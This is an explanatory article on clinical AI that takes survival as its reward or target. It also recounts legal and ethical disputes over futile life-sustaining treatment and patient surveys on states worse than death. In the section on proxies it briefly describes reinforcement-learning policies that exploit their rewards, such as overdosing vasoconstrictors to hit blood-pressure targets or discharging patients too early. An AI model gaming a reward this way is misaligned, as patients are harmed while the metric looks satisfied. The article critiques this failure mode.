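# Survival as the goal of clinical AI, and what medicine learned from futile treatment

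## How survival becomes the goal of a clinical AI system

Clinical AI is software that finds patterns in patient data and uses them to help clinicians diagnose, forecast or treat. Much of the research concerns intensive care, where monitors produce data by the minute and many patients die. Developers there often try to predict or improve survival, and researchers often judge the results by it. Medicine has used the same measure for longer. Over roughly fifty years, doctors, families and courts have found that keeping a patient alive can harm that patient, and they still disagree about when it does.

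An invented case shows how treatment can keep a patient alive without clearly benefiting her. A woman of 71 falls down a flight of stairs and injures her brain. Ten days later she is still unconscious, a ventilator breathes for her, and drugs hold up her blood pressure. Both are life-sustaining treatments, meaning that she would probably die soon without them. Her doctors think that if they continue, she will probably be alive in a month but will probably never speak again or recognise her children. She once told her son that she would not want to live like that. The doctors hesitate to say that she would be better off for surviving, and her son says she would not.

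*Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a system that researchers have built for patients with injuries like hers. Every two hours, the software chooses a range for the patient's temperature and another for her blood pressure. Its developers scored it at plus 50 if the patient was alive at 28 days and minus 50 if she was dead. They added 0.3 points for each point her SOFA score fell. SOFA is a standard measure of organ failure that grades six organ systems, including consciousness, from 0 to 4. Waking fully from the deepest coma therefore adds at most 1.2 points, compared with the 100-point difference between survival and death. The final reward is 50 whether the woman is still on the ventilator at day 28 or has walked out of the hospital.

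### Reward, prediction and yardstick

In the brain-injury system, survival is the reward, the number used to score each outcome. It also makes up most of the objective, the quantity the software is built to maximize. Anything left out of the objective influences the recommended treatment only if it affects something the objective includes.

Survival can also be the outcome that a system is trained to predict. Developers train the software on the records of past patients, labeled with who lived and who died, so that it can estimate a new patient's risk of death. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,263 studies published between July 2020 and June 2024. Predicting death was the most common aim among the 1,238 studies of systems not yet in use on a ward, accounting for 403 of them,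 or about a third.

A predictor of this kind has no goal of its own, and its effect depends on what staff do with the score. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, covers two very different uses. Dean and colleagues studied a decision-support tool used to improve survival in pneumonia. They reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days in a study of 6,848 patients. Manz and colleagues used machine learning to decide when to nudge clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about what they wanted from their care. These conversations gave patients a chance to say how much they valued survival. Among 20,506 patients, the share with such a conversation on record rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

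The records do affect the score, though. Some of the deaths in them followed a treatment limitation, a decision to withhold or withdraw some life-sustaining treatment. If doctors have usually withdrawn ventilators from patients like the woman with the brain injury, a predictor will give her a high risk of death partly because of those withdrawals. If her own doctors then withdraw her ventilator because the score is high, the prediction will have helped cause the death it predicted. This is called a self-fulfilling prediction. De Lazzaro, Barletta and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, accept that AI may inform a prognosis but want decisions to limit treatment to remain shared and to rest on clinical judgement and the patient's values.

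The remaining way for survival to become the goal is through evaluation. Buyers may judge a tool by the death rate even if it contains no reward for survival and no forecast of death. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that automatically summons a hospital's emergency team. The alert was associated with more call-outs and fewer inpatient deaths. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found ten randomised trials, the strictest kind of study, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some step in care, such as how early staff noticed a patient getting worse, but only two reported fewer deaths.

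Evaluations of clinical AI can measure more than deaths. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a trial protocol from October 2026, uses cardiac arrests as its main outcome and deaths as a secondary one. It also includes a check of brain function at discharge for patients who had an arrest. Hospitals are accountable for their death rates whether or not they use AI.

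### States, actions, rewards and policies

Most systems that recommend treatment use reinforcement learning, a way of training software to choose a series of actions that maximizes the total reward. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) explains why this method appeals to intensive-care researchers. A doctor treating sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure, must decide repeatedly about antibiotics, fluids, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation, and each choice changes both the patient's condition and the remaining options.

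A simpler problem shows the parts more clearly. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* deals with patients who arrive at hospital short of breath, and with one decision a day: whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys shed fluid. The state is the patient's condition that day, which the software boils down from the health record to one of a limited number of types. The action is to give the drug or not. The reward is zero every day until the stay ends or reaches its eighth day. Then it is 100 if the patient has gone home alive and minus 100 if the patient has died. The policy is the rule that the software ends up with, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total

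$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\right]$$

where $R(s_t)$ is the reward on day $t$ and $\gamma$, here 0.99, is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Its designers describe the result as roughly an attempt to minimise the overall death rate. The discount has a small side effect. A death on day 8 costs about 92 points where a death on admission costs 100, so postponing a death by a week registers as a gain, whatever the week is like for the patient.

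Clinical software learns from records of what doctors did and what happened next, because nobody can let it experiment on patients millions of times, as it can with a game. People still have to choose the reward it learns to maximize, and *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, repeats a warning from earlier reviews that changing the reward can fundamentally change what the software recommends.

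In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the developers of the AI Clinician, a sepsis system from Imperial College London, explained rewards using the example of a chess program that is trained by being rewarded for winning. The example is a good introduction, but winning is a chess player's only aim, while patients hope for more than survival from intensive care.

### Why developers choose death

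Developers have sound reasons for choosing survival as the goal. Death matters more than almost anything else that can happen in a hospital, observers rarely disagree about whether it has happened, and the records nearly always include it. Its presence in the records has probably influenced the choice most. In the review by Berkhout and colleagues, 46% of the 1,215 studies that developed a model used a version of MIMIC, a research database of intensive-care records from a single Boston hospital. MIMIC includes deaths, many of them after discharge, but has no systematic follow-up on whether survivors could later dress themselves or were glad to be alive. According to *Smart Imitator*, a 2025 study, earlier systems for recommending treatment mainly used mortality as their reward.

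Developers most often raise technical drawbacks. A reward that arrives only at the end gives the software no feedback on earlier decisions, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out, so it is hard to tell which of them deserved the credit. The reward is also noisy. *medR* (2026), which proposes a different way of building rewards, notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best treatment.

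The usual remedy is to add smaller rewards for signs of improvement during the stay, but these mostly serve survival as well. *DeepEN* (2025), which describes a system for tube feeding, tried several sizes for the extra rewards and settled on a total of about a fifth of the final reward, because larger values pulled the software away from survival, which was meant to stay dominant. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) trains a language model to treat sepsis, giving it 15 points if the patient survives and minus 15 if the patient dies. It also subtracts points if organ failure worsens or if lactate, a warning sign in the blood, rises, and it subtracts a fixed 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. All of these terms describe the patient's body or the correctness of the treatment.

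A reward of plus or minus 50 for 28-day survival is the same for a patient who came off the ventilator on day 3 and for one who never will, provided both are alive on day 28. It doesn't account for pain, or for whether the patient can think or move. It also doesn't depend on what the patient wanted, so survival counts the same for someone who asked for every possible treatment and someone who refused it in writing. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a 2025 review, notes that for many people reward in medicine simply means longer survival, and lists tolerability, cost and quality of life among the things this leaves out. Health economists have tried to combine survival and quality of life in one measure, the quality-adjusted life year, and hospitals have argued for decades about when treatment is futile, but the survival reward incorporates neither that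 measure nor that debate.

### Survival as a proxy

In these systems survival is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A proxy can be a good measure for years and then stop being one when it becomes a target. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control.

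Simpler proxies illustrate the mechanism. Low blood pressure is dangerous in sepsis, so a higher reading is usually a good sign. But Gottesman and colleagues warn that software rewarded only for hitting blood-pressure targets might do so by overdosing patients on drugs that narrow the blood vessels, causing lasting harm. Short hospital stays usually mean that patients recovered quickly, but Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that rewarding short stays can also reward sending people home too soon. According to Zhao, a policy can exploit whatever its reward leaves out and still be mathematically optimal.

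Survival is a much better proxy than either, since a dead patient cannot benefit from anything. But many of the survivors in hospital records were going to do reasonably well, which makes survival look like a closer match for recovery than it may be for other patients. Pushing harder for survival would add patients who would have died under ordinary care, and some of them will be as badly injured as the woman on the ventilator. How many is an empirical question, and the answer may vary a good deal from one illness to the next. *medR* raises the same concern: "Simply maximizing survival may move the patient away from wellbeing." It instead rewards improving physiology "as a proxy of survival", then uses mortality to check whether the reward was a good one, so survival is still the standard by which the reward is judged.

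Dropping survival from the reward looks worse. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained two dosing policies on 47,144 intensive-care stays, one to reduce pain and the other to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The more closely doctors' actual doses had matched the pain-only policy, the more often patients died (a correlation of 0.119). Closer matches to the joint policy went with fewer deaths (−0.316). These are correlations in old records, the first of them weak, and they cannot prove that following either policy would have changed who died. Still, they are a reason to keep survival in the reward alongside other goals. Someone must then decide how much weight each goal gets, and Zhao regards such weights as judgements about trade-offs that researchers should test openly.

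### What hospitals use, and what is still research

Predictive AI is already common in American hospitals. In a government survey for 2024, 71% of hospitals had it in their health-record systems, and 92% of those used it to forecast how inpatients would fare (Healthcare Brew, *Use of predictive AI in hospitals is growing*, 2025). The use of software to recommend treatment grew by only two percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while automated billing grew by 25, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology-policy office. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI, which writes text, in their health-record systems in 2024. By 2026, 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey were using some form of AI (Garewal, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes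 Hold*, 2026).

Intensive care lags behind in putting AI into clinical use. Only 25 of the 1,263 studies that Berkhout and colleagues reviewed had put a model into a clinical setting. About half of those 25 analysed images or video, and none predicted death. None of the 40 reinforcement-learning models or the 30 language models had reached a clinical setting. The review excluded tools whose scope went beyond intensive care, which helps to explain why its figures are much lower than those for hospitals. De Lazzaro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still describe the evidence for reinforcement learning on ventilators as largely retrospective. Trials are scarce across clinical AI. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) counts 86 randomised evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings worldwide up to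 2024.

One planned step towards using the AI Clinician at the bedside is a real-time study listed by the software company Veeva. The study excludes patients who are "not for full active care" and those whom doctors do not expect to live another day. This is a reasonable precaution for an early study, but it also excludes many of the patients for whom survival and benefit are most likely to differ.

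### Two opposite errors

The woman's doctors can make two kinds of mistake. They can prolong a life she would not have wanted, either through weeks of tubes and infections before she dies anyway or for years in a condition she had dreaded. They can also stop treatment that would have helped, because the prognosis was too pessimistic or because someone misjudged what she would accept. People with severe brain injuries sometimes recover further than their doctors expected.

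Rewarding an AI system for keeping patients alive makes it more likely that doctors will keep a patient alive against her wishes. If staff treat a prediction of death as certain, they are more likely to withdraw her ventilator too early. Death rates are a poor guide to either error. The hospital counts the first as a success. The second is recorded as a death that everyone expected from the prognosis, and nobody finds out whether she would have woken.

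## Futility disputes in hospitals, courts and legislatures

### The right to refuse

For most of medical history, a patient who could not breathe or swallow soon died, so doctors rarely had to ask whether keeping such a patient alive did any good. Ventilators and high-calorie tube feeding made it a practical question. At a New Jersey trial in 1975, the neurologist Julius Korein testified that medicine could now replace almost anything outside the brain, and so could keep a person alive whose brain was beyond repair.

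The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *In Re Quinlan* (1976) sets out the facts of Karen Ann Quinlan's case. In April 1975 she stopped breathing for at least two periods of 15 minutes, for unknown reasons, and entered a persistent vegetative state. She slept, woke, blinked and cried out but was unaware of anything around her. A ventilator helped her breathe and a nasal tube fed her. Her father asked to become her guardian, with power to have the ventilator turned off. Her doctors, the hospital, the county prosecutor and the state opposed him. According to Religion Unplugged's *50 Years After Quinlan*, the doctors argued that the decision belonged to medical experts and that professional norms required aggressive efforts to sustain life. The trial judge ruled against the family.

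The state's Supreme Court unanimously sided with her father. It held that the constitutional right of privacy includes a right to refuse treatment, and that the state's interest in keeping a patient alive weakens "as the degree of bodily invasion increases and the prognosis dims". The court gave little weight to remarks Quinlan had once made to friends, and let her guardian and family decide what she would have chosen. If her doctors concluded that she had no reasonable possibility of regaining awareness, and a hospital ethics committee agreed, they could withdraw the ventilator without criminal or civil liability, however long she might have lived on it.

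Her doctors then weaned her off the ventilator, and she kept breathing. Experts had testified that she would not regain awareness and would probably die soon after the ventilator was removed, and no physician had been willing to predict that she could live more than a year. She lived until 1985 without regaining consciousness.

Nancy Cruzan's case was about how much proof of a patient's wishes a court should require. In 1983 she lost control of her car in Missouri, and her brain went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, but she could breathe on her own and needed only a feeding tube. Medical experts thought she could live another thirty years. When her parents asked the hospital to stop the feeding, staff refused to do so without a court's approval. A former housemate recalled Cruzan saying that she would not want to go on living unless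 she could do so at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court considered this recollection too unreliable and ruled against the parents.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), five of the nine justices upheld the Missouri decision. They assumed that a competent adult may refuse even life-saving food and water, but allowed a state to demand clear and convincing evidence of the wishes of a patient who can no longer decide. One reason was that a medical advance or the patient's unexpected death may still correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, or limit its effects, while nobody can correct a wrongful withdrawal. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, replied that from the patient's point of view an error in either direction is irrevocable. A later ruling cannot give back years spent in a condition she would have refused. After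 friends of Cruzan came forward with more evidence, a Missouri judge allowed her parents to stop the feeding, and she died in December 1990.

The majority also allowed a state to decline to judge the quality of anyone's life and to assert an unqualified interest in preserving it. Survival rewards in clinical AI similarly value survival without judging its quality, but they lack the justices' requirement that courts weigh the state's interest against the patient's right to refuse treatment.

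### When families asked for more

By 1990 hospitals were also facing disputes in which the family wanted treatment and the doctors wanted to stop. Miles's *Informed Demand for Non-Beneficial Medical Treatment* describes the decline of Helga Wanglie, who arrived at Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis on 1 January 1990, aged 85 and short of breath. Doctors put her on a ventilator. For some months she recognised her family and sometimes showed discomfort. Then her heart stopped during an attempt to wean her off the ventilator, and she remained unconscious after resuscitation. When a physician suggested that the family consider withdrawing life support, they moved her back to the medical center.

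By late 1990, repeated examinations had confirmed that Helga Wanglie was permanently unconscious and would always need a ventilator. The Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie* reports that staff first continued treatment to give her family time to see that it was futile, but later considered this a mistake. Months of meetings widened the disagreement. Her husband, Oliver, said that only God can take life. In early 1991, the hospital asked a court to remove the family from her medical decisions and appoint an independent conservator to decide about the ventilator (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

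The court ruled for her husband in July 1991, and she died three days later. The judge found him the most suitable person to speak for her, but did not decide the question the hospital had wanted answered, whether doctors must provide treatment they believe cannot help.

Federal judges heard a futility dispute in the case of Baby K, who was born in Virginia in October 1992 with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain fails to develop. The trial court found in *Matter of Baby K* that she was permanently unconscious and could not see, hear or feel pain, though she had a working brain stem and a normal heartbeat. Her mother wanted the hospital to put her on a ventilator whenever she struggled to breathe. The hospital asked the court to declare that it did not have to, and the baby's father and court-appointed guardian supported the request.

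The hospital lost *In the Matter of Baby "K"* (1994) in the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The court relied on the Emergency Medical Treatment and Active Labor Act, which Congress passed in 1986 to stop hospitals from turning away emergency patients who could not pay. The hospital argued that the Act did not cover treatment that doctors considered medically or ethically inappropriate. As *EMTALA may be at odds with appropriate treatment* explains, the court found no such exception and held that the Act overrode Virginia law, which would have let the doctors refuse. Baby K lived for about two and a half years and died on her sixth visit to the emergency department. In 1996, the same court narrowed the ruling's reach by holding that the Act covers immediate stabilisation but not long-term care after admission.

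In 2008 Rubén Betancourt, 73, suffered brain damage at Trinitas Hospital in New Jersey when his breathing tube came out after surgery to remove a tumour. He became dependent on a ventilator, a feeding tube and dialysis. His doctors believed he was in a persistent vegetative state and wanted to end dialysis, but his daughter Jacqueline disagreed. In 2009 a judge made her his guardian and barred the hospital from stopping treatment. He died that May. In 2010, with the two sides still disagreeing about his diagnosis, an appeals court dismissed the hospital's appeal as moot and declined to set a general rule.

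These rulings established who could speak for a patient and what one federal law required in emergencies, but not when treatment stops helping. In the Wanglie and Baby K cases, the parties largely agreed on the prognosis but disagreed about whether an unconscious life was worth sustaining.

### Defining futility

Hospitals that called a treatment futile needed to explain what they meant. Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen offered an influential definition in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 1990, the year Wanglie entered hospital. They distinguished a treatment's effect on part of the body from its benefit to the patient as a whole. A ventilator, for example, can fill the lungs with air without benefiting the patient.

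"Medical Futility: Its Meaning and Ethical Implications" (1990) proposed two kinds of futility, either of which would entitle a doctor to withhold treatment without the patient's consent. A treatment is quantitatively futile if doctors conclude, from their own experience, that of their colleagues or published data, that it has been useless in the last 100 cases. It is qualitatively futile if it merely keeps a patient alive but permanently unconscious, or cannot end the patient's total dependence on intensive care.

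A run of 100 failures does not show that success is impossible. Suppose that the true chance of success is $p$ and that the cases are comparable and independent. The chance of seeing no successes in 100 cases is then $(1-p)^{100}$. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

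A run of 100 failures is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, as Schneiderman and his colleagues acknowledged. A hospital that stopped treating 1,000 such patients might miss as many as 30 successes. If the true rate were 1%, 100 failures in a row would still occur more than a third of the time. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take about 300 consecutive failures, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. Few doctors see that many comparable patients, and if some patients died because doctors had already given up on them, the failures are even weaker evidence that treatment is futile.

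The arithmetic also depends on what counts as success. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with injuries like those of the woman who fell down the stairs, perhaps 80 are alive after a month and none ever speaks again. The success rate is 80% if the aim is survival and zero if the aim is conversation. Wanglie's ventilator kept her alive for more than a year, so the hospital could call it futile only by holding that keeping her alive was not enough.

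*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main objections. Someone must choose the probability below which treatment is no longer worth trying, and no amount of data can show whether 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% is right. A patient who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably accept very poor odds. Qualitative futility is also disputed because people disagree about which lives are worth prolonging and who should judge.

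The word "futile" can also conceal rationing. Prince and colleagues cite research in which doctors sometimes told patients that treatment was futile when the main reason for stopping was its cost or its demand on scarce resources. A patient who hears "futile" may conclude that nothing more could help. Giving the bed to someone who would benefit more may be defensible, but the family can dispute that reason if they are told it.

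Doctors themselves remain divided. When Medscape surveyed more than 10,000 American physicians in 2010, 23.6% said they would give life-sustaining treatment they judged futile, 37% said they would not, and 39.4% said it depended.

### The Texas procedure

With no agreed definition, some hospitals and legislators turned to procedure. They tried to settle who would review a dispute, how much warning the family would get and when treatment could stop. Texas put such a procedure into law with its Advance Directives Act of 1999. In its original form the process ran as follows:

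1. A doctor declined to provide treatment that the patient or surrogate had requested, and an ethics or medical committee reviewed the refusal while treatment continued.
2. The family received at least 48 hours' notice of the committee's meeting and could attend.
3. The committee gave the family a written explanation of its decision.
4. If the committee agreed with the doctor, the hospital helped the family look for another doctor or hospital willing to provide the treatment.
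5. If nobody had accepted the patient after ten days, the hospital could stop treatment. Staff who had followed the process were immune from civil and criminal liability.

A judge could extend the ten days, but only if a willing provider was reasonably likely to be found in the extra time. The judge did not review whether the committee was right. Critics objected that the process merely moved the decision from one doctor to a group of doctors, often at the same hospital, and that the Act gave the committee no criteria.

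Most disputes never reached the last step. Robert Fine, who directed clinical ethics at Baylor Health Care System, gathered two to five years of figures from each of 16 large Texas hospitals. Of 974 ethics consultations about futility, 65 ended in a formal letter supporting withdrawal. The hospitals withdrew treatment in 27 cases, and another 22 patients died while waiting for a transfer. The low number is hard to interpret. Some families may have come to agree with the doctors, and others may have given in because they expected to lose.

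Tinslee Lewis's case shows what critics feared. She was a baby with severe heart and lung disease, and in 2019 her Fort Worth hospital moved to withdraw treatment because doctors believed it was making her suffer without hope of recovery. Courts kept the treatment going while her mother fought the decision, and in 2022 she went home, still on a ventilator. Under the ordinary ten-day timetable she would probably have died in 2019, though her return home does not settle whether the treatment was in her interests.

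Court challenges to the Act itself made less progress. Evelyn Kelly sued over the treatment of her son, Chris Dunn, after a Houston hospital invoked the procedure. The Texas Medical Association's *Preserving Do No Harm* recounts that a trial judge told her any change would have to come from the legislature. An appeals court then declared the case moot, and the state's Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

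Legislators had already required hospitals in 2015 to continue artificial nutrition and hydration in most cases even after other treatment stopped, and in 2017 they added rules on do-not-resuscitate orders. The largest revision came in 2023. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis C.S.H.B. 3162*, virtually everyone involved in end-of-life decisions was by then unhappy with the existing law. The Texas Hospital Association's *House Bill 3162* (2023) describes the changes, which took effect that September and apply only to patients who cannot decide or communicate.

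| | Before September 2023 | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the committee meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| Time to find another provider after the decision | 10 days | 25 days |
| Grounds for the committee's decision | No list in the statute | Five listed considerations, and no judgement on quality of life |
| Surgery to make transfer easier | Not required | A breathing or feeding tube through the skin, if it makes another hospital more likely to accept the patient and other conditions hold |
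| Reports to the state | Not required | Within 180 days of notifying the family |

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023) requires a committee reviewing life-sustaining treatment to consider whether the treatment would prolong dying or hasten death, and whether it would cause severe, lasting and measurable physical pain that outweighs its benefit. It must also consider whether the treatment would seriously worsen other life-threatening problems, meets the prevailing standard of care, or contradicts the patient's clearly documented wishes. The committee may consider a disability the patient had before admission only if it is relevant to whether the treatment is medically appropriate.

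The Act thus rules out qualitative futility as a stated reason for stopping treatment, but committees must still make value judgements. A committee cannot decide whether pain outweighs the benefit of treatment without deciding how much the patient benefits from being alive, even though the Act declares that a decision on any of the five grounds is not a judgement on quality of life.

There is little evidence about how the new rules work. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) recorded no cases between September and December 2023, but hospitals have 180 days to report, so even a dispute that began on the first day did not have to be reported until late February 2024. Campaigners want to abolish the countdown altogether and guarantee review by an impartial judge, according to Live Action's *Texas amends life support rule*. A 2025 bill that would have exposed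 doctors to harsher penalties failed, according to the Texas Medical Association's *2025 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2025), and the 2023 procedure remains in force.

### "Potentially inappropriate" treatment

In 2015 four American critical-care societies and one European one issued a joint statement on disputed treatment. They reserved "futile" for the rare request that cannot achieve its physiological goal, and said clinicians should refuse such requests. For most disputes they recommended the term "potentially inappropriate", which covers treatment that has at least some chance of doing what the patient or family wants, but that clinicians believe they should not provide because of competing ethical considerations.

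Under these definitions, Wanglie's ventilator was potentially inappropriate, because it had the effect her husband wanted and the hospital's objection was ethical. The word "potentially" marks the doctor's view as a claim that others still have to examine.

The societies wanted hospitals to prevent most conflicts through early conversation and expert help. For conflicts that persisted, they set out seven steps: bring in expert consultants, tell the surrogate how the process works, get a second medical opinion, have a multidisciplinary hospital committee review the case, offer the surrogate a chance to seek a transfer, explain how to appeal outside the hospital, and carry out the decision. Texas law provides for the committee review and the search for a transfer. Texas courts can give families more time, but the Act provides no outside review of whether the committee was right.

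Canada differs on that point. Prince and colleagues describe it as prohibiting doctors from withdrawing potentially life-sustaining treatment on their own authority, and say the surrogate or an independent board has the final say. The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court of Canada's 2013 decision about Hassan Rasouli, who had been unconscious in a Toronto hospital since complications from brain surgery in 2010. His doctors wanted to remove his ventilator, and his wife refused. During the case, doctors changed his diagnosis from a vegetative to a minimally conscious state. The court held that under Ontario law withdrawing life support counts as treatment and therefore requires consent. Doctors who think a surrogate is deciding wrongly can go to the province's Consent and Capacity Board, which considers the patient's earlier wishes and best interests. The ruling interprets an Ontario statute,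 and practice in other provinces varies.

Texas and Ontario put the burden of acting on different people. In Texas, once a committee agrees with the doctor, treatment may stop after 25 days unless the family finds another provider or persuades a judge to allow more time. In Ontario, treatment continues until the surrogate consents to stopping it or the doctors persuade the board. The Texas system therefore carries more risk of stopping too early, while Ontario's carries more risk of prolonging a life that the patient would not have wanted.

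### What AI could add to a dispute

Prince and colleagues ask whether AI could improve these decisions even without an agreed definition of futility. Their review is largely theoretical and draws on existing tools for prediction and for resolving disputes. No trial has yet shown that such tools reduce conflict over life-sustaining treatment.

For disputes about qualitative futility, they suggest software that compares the patient's goals with the prognosis and medical history. It could produce a table showing where family and doctors agree, where they differ and which disagreements rest on factual mistakes. A system trained on the patient's writings might also help a surrogate work out what the patient would have wanted. If such a tool had existed in 1990, it might have given the courts more evidence than a housemate's memory of one conversation.

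AI could most obviously help with quantitative futility by improving forecasts. Prince and colleagues point to models that predict death among ventilated patients at 30 days, 90 days and one year. A model trained on thousands of comparable records could give a narrower estimate than a doctor who remembers 100 failures. To limit self-fulfilling predictions, the researchers propose giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, although this leaves the model with less to learn from.

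Rationing calls for estimates of both cost and benefit. Prince and colleagues knew of no AI model that predicts the two together. One of their suggestions is to rank patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiply the two ranks. This gives cost and success equal weight, a value judgment that somebody would have to defend to the patients who ranked last. A system that showed the results under several standards of fairness would at least make that judgment visible.

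AI might also support the procedure itself. A hospital could survey local people about when treatment should stop, then use a model to compare a family's request with the range of opinion in the community. The comparison could help a committee notice that its own view is unusual, but it could also count against a family like the Wanglies, whose religious conviction might be uncommon without being unreasonable. Other tools would have each side rank what matters most to it, as a program called Family Winner does for divorcing couples. Those couples can trade a car for a share of the savings, but a decision about whether to keep a patient on a ventilator can't be split that way.

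Each of these uses could also make a dispute worse. If the model's forecast differs from the doctor's, it adds a third position to the disagreement. Families already distrust doctors who do not say plainly whether the reason for stopping treatment is medical or financial, and a model whose output cannot be explained may deepen that distrust. Prince and colleagues reply that doctors cannot always explain their judgements either, and that greater accuracy may sometimes justify less transparency. They insist that the tools be at least as accurate as the alternatives, and that doctors or courts keep final responsibility.

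They are clear that machine learning cannot determine what chance of benefit is too small to justify treatment. Suppose a model correctly gives a patient a 2% chance of leaving hospital alive. Her son may see that as a reason to continue and her doctor as a reason to stop, though both understand the number. More data could change the estimate to 1.8%, but could not show which of them was right. In Wanglie's case, even a perfect forecast would have changed little, because her husband wanted her kept alive even if she never woke up.

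## Surveys of how people value states of health, and the quality-adjusted life year

Surveys can show how many patients would agree with Helga Wanglie's husband that an unconscious life is worth sustaining, and how many would agree with her doctors. Health economists have turned people's answers into numbers so that they can include a year on a ventilator and a year in good health in the same calculation.

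### States that patients rate as worse than death

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern asked 180 inpatients at a Philadelphia hospital to compare ten states of health with death. The patients were 60 or older, had advanced cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease, and had no treatment limitation on record. In *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), the researchers noted that hospital studies commonly use mortality as a main outcome because nearly everyone wants to avoid death. They knew of no evidence on whether hospital patients would consider some states worse than death.

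Patients could rate a state as worse than death, equal to death, or a little, somewhat or much better than death. The Penn Gazette reports that slightly more than half rated bowel and bladder incontinence as worse than death, and a similar majority said the same of relying on a breathing machine. Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) puts each figure at about 70% when patients who rated the state as equal to death are included. Counted the same way, the figure was also about 70% for being unable to get out of bed, about 60% for constant confusion, about 55% for a feeding tube and a little over 50% for needing care around the clock. More than half thought living in a nursing home was better than death.

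Patients minded some other limitations much less. Albert (2016), in *Worse than death?...Dependence*, puts using a wheelchair, constant moderate pain and being housebound at less than 15% each, again counting "equal" and "worse" together. Fewer than 5% rated a wheelchair as actually worse than death, according to Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?*

Even for the most dreaded states, about three patients in ten thought life was better than death. The majority's answers need careful interpretation. Rubin said she did not believe most people with incontinence would choose to die. In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, she said that some patients may have pictured incontinence alone and others a general collapse. People asked about one problem also tend to overlook the rest of life, and most of those she surveyed were not in the states they were rating.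 Someone can call a state worse than death and still accept treatment in the hope of recovering or to stay alive for family. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* urges doctors to be particularly cautious about applying such opinions to patients who have permanently lost their cognitive capacities and never said what they wanted.

In *Appraisal of health states worse than death in patients with acute stroke*, 80 patients with a recent stroke gave similar answers. Being on a breathing machine was rated as equal to or worse than death by 66% of them, as was having a feeding tube. The share was 62% for persistent confusion and 58% for being unable to communicate. For incontinence it was 50%, well below the Philadelphia figure.

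In interviews, people can name the states themselves. For *What Matters to Patients and Their Families During and After Critical Illness* (2021), Auriemma, Harhay and colleagues interviewed 19 former intensive-care patients and 30 relatives of patients. About a quarter put survival above everything else, while most attached conditions to it. Nine people said nothing could be worse than death. Eleven named being unable to communicate as worse than death, eleven named severe physical disability, nine named dependence on machines, and six named severe or constant pain. Those who named machines had generally been on a ventilator or watched a relative on one, so inexperience doesn't explain their answers. One relative would have kept a patient in intensive care for a year despite being certain that the patient would dislike it. The study could not include the patients with the worst outcomes.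 Of the 81 who had agreed to further contact, 27 died before an interview and 16 did not regain the capacity to decide.

For some people, the treatment is as much of a worry as the outcome. In *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) asked 26 former intensive-care patients what chance of survival would make them willing to go through intensive care again. The median answer was 30%, with a range from 1% to 90%, and one person would have refused whatever the chance. Of the 25 who completed a questionnaire about their memories, 13 recalled thinking that someone was trying to harm them. A 43-year-old firefighter said no money would make him repeat his five or six days there, yet he would accept a 1% chance of survival for the sake of his boys. Many participants came from support groups or follow-up clinics, and the 30% figure is far too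 uncertain to use as a cut-off.

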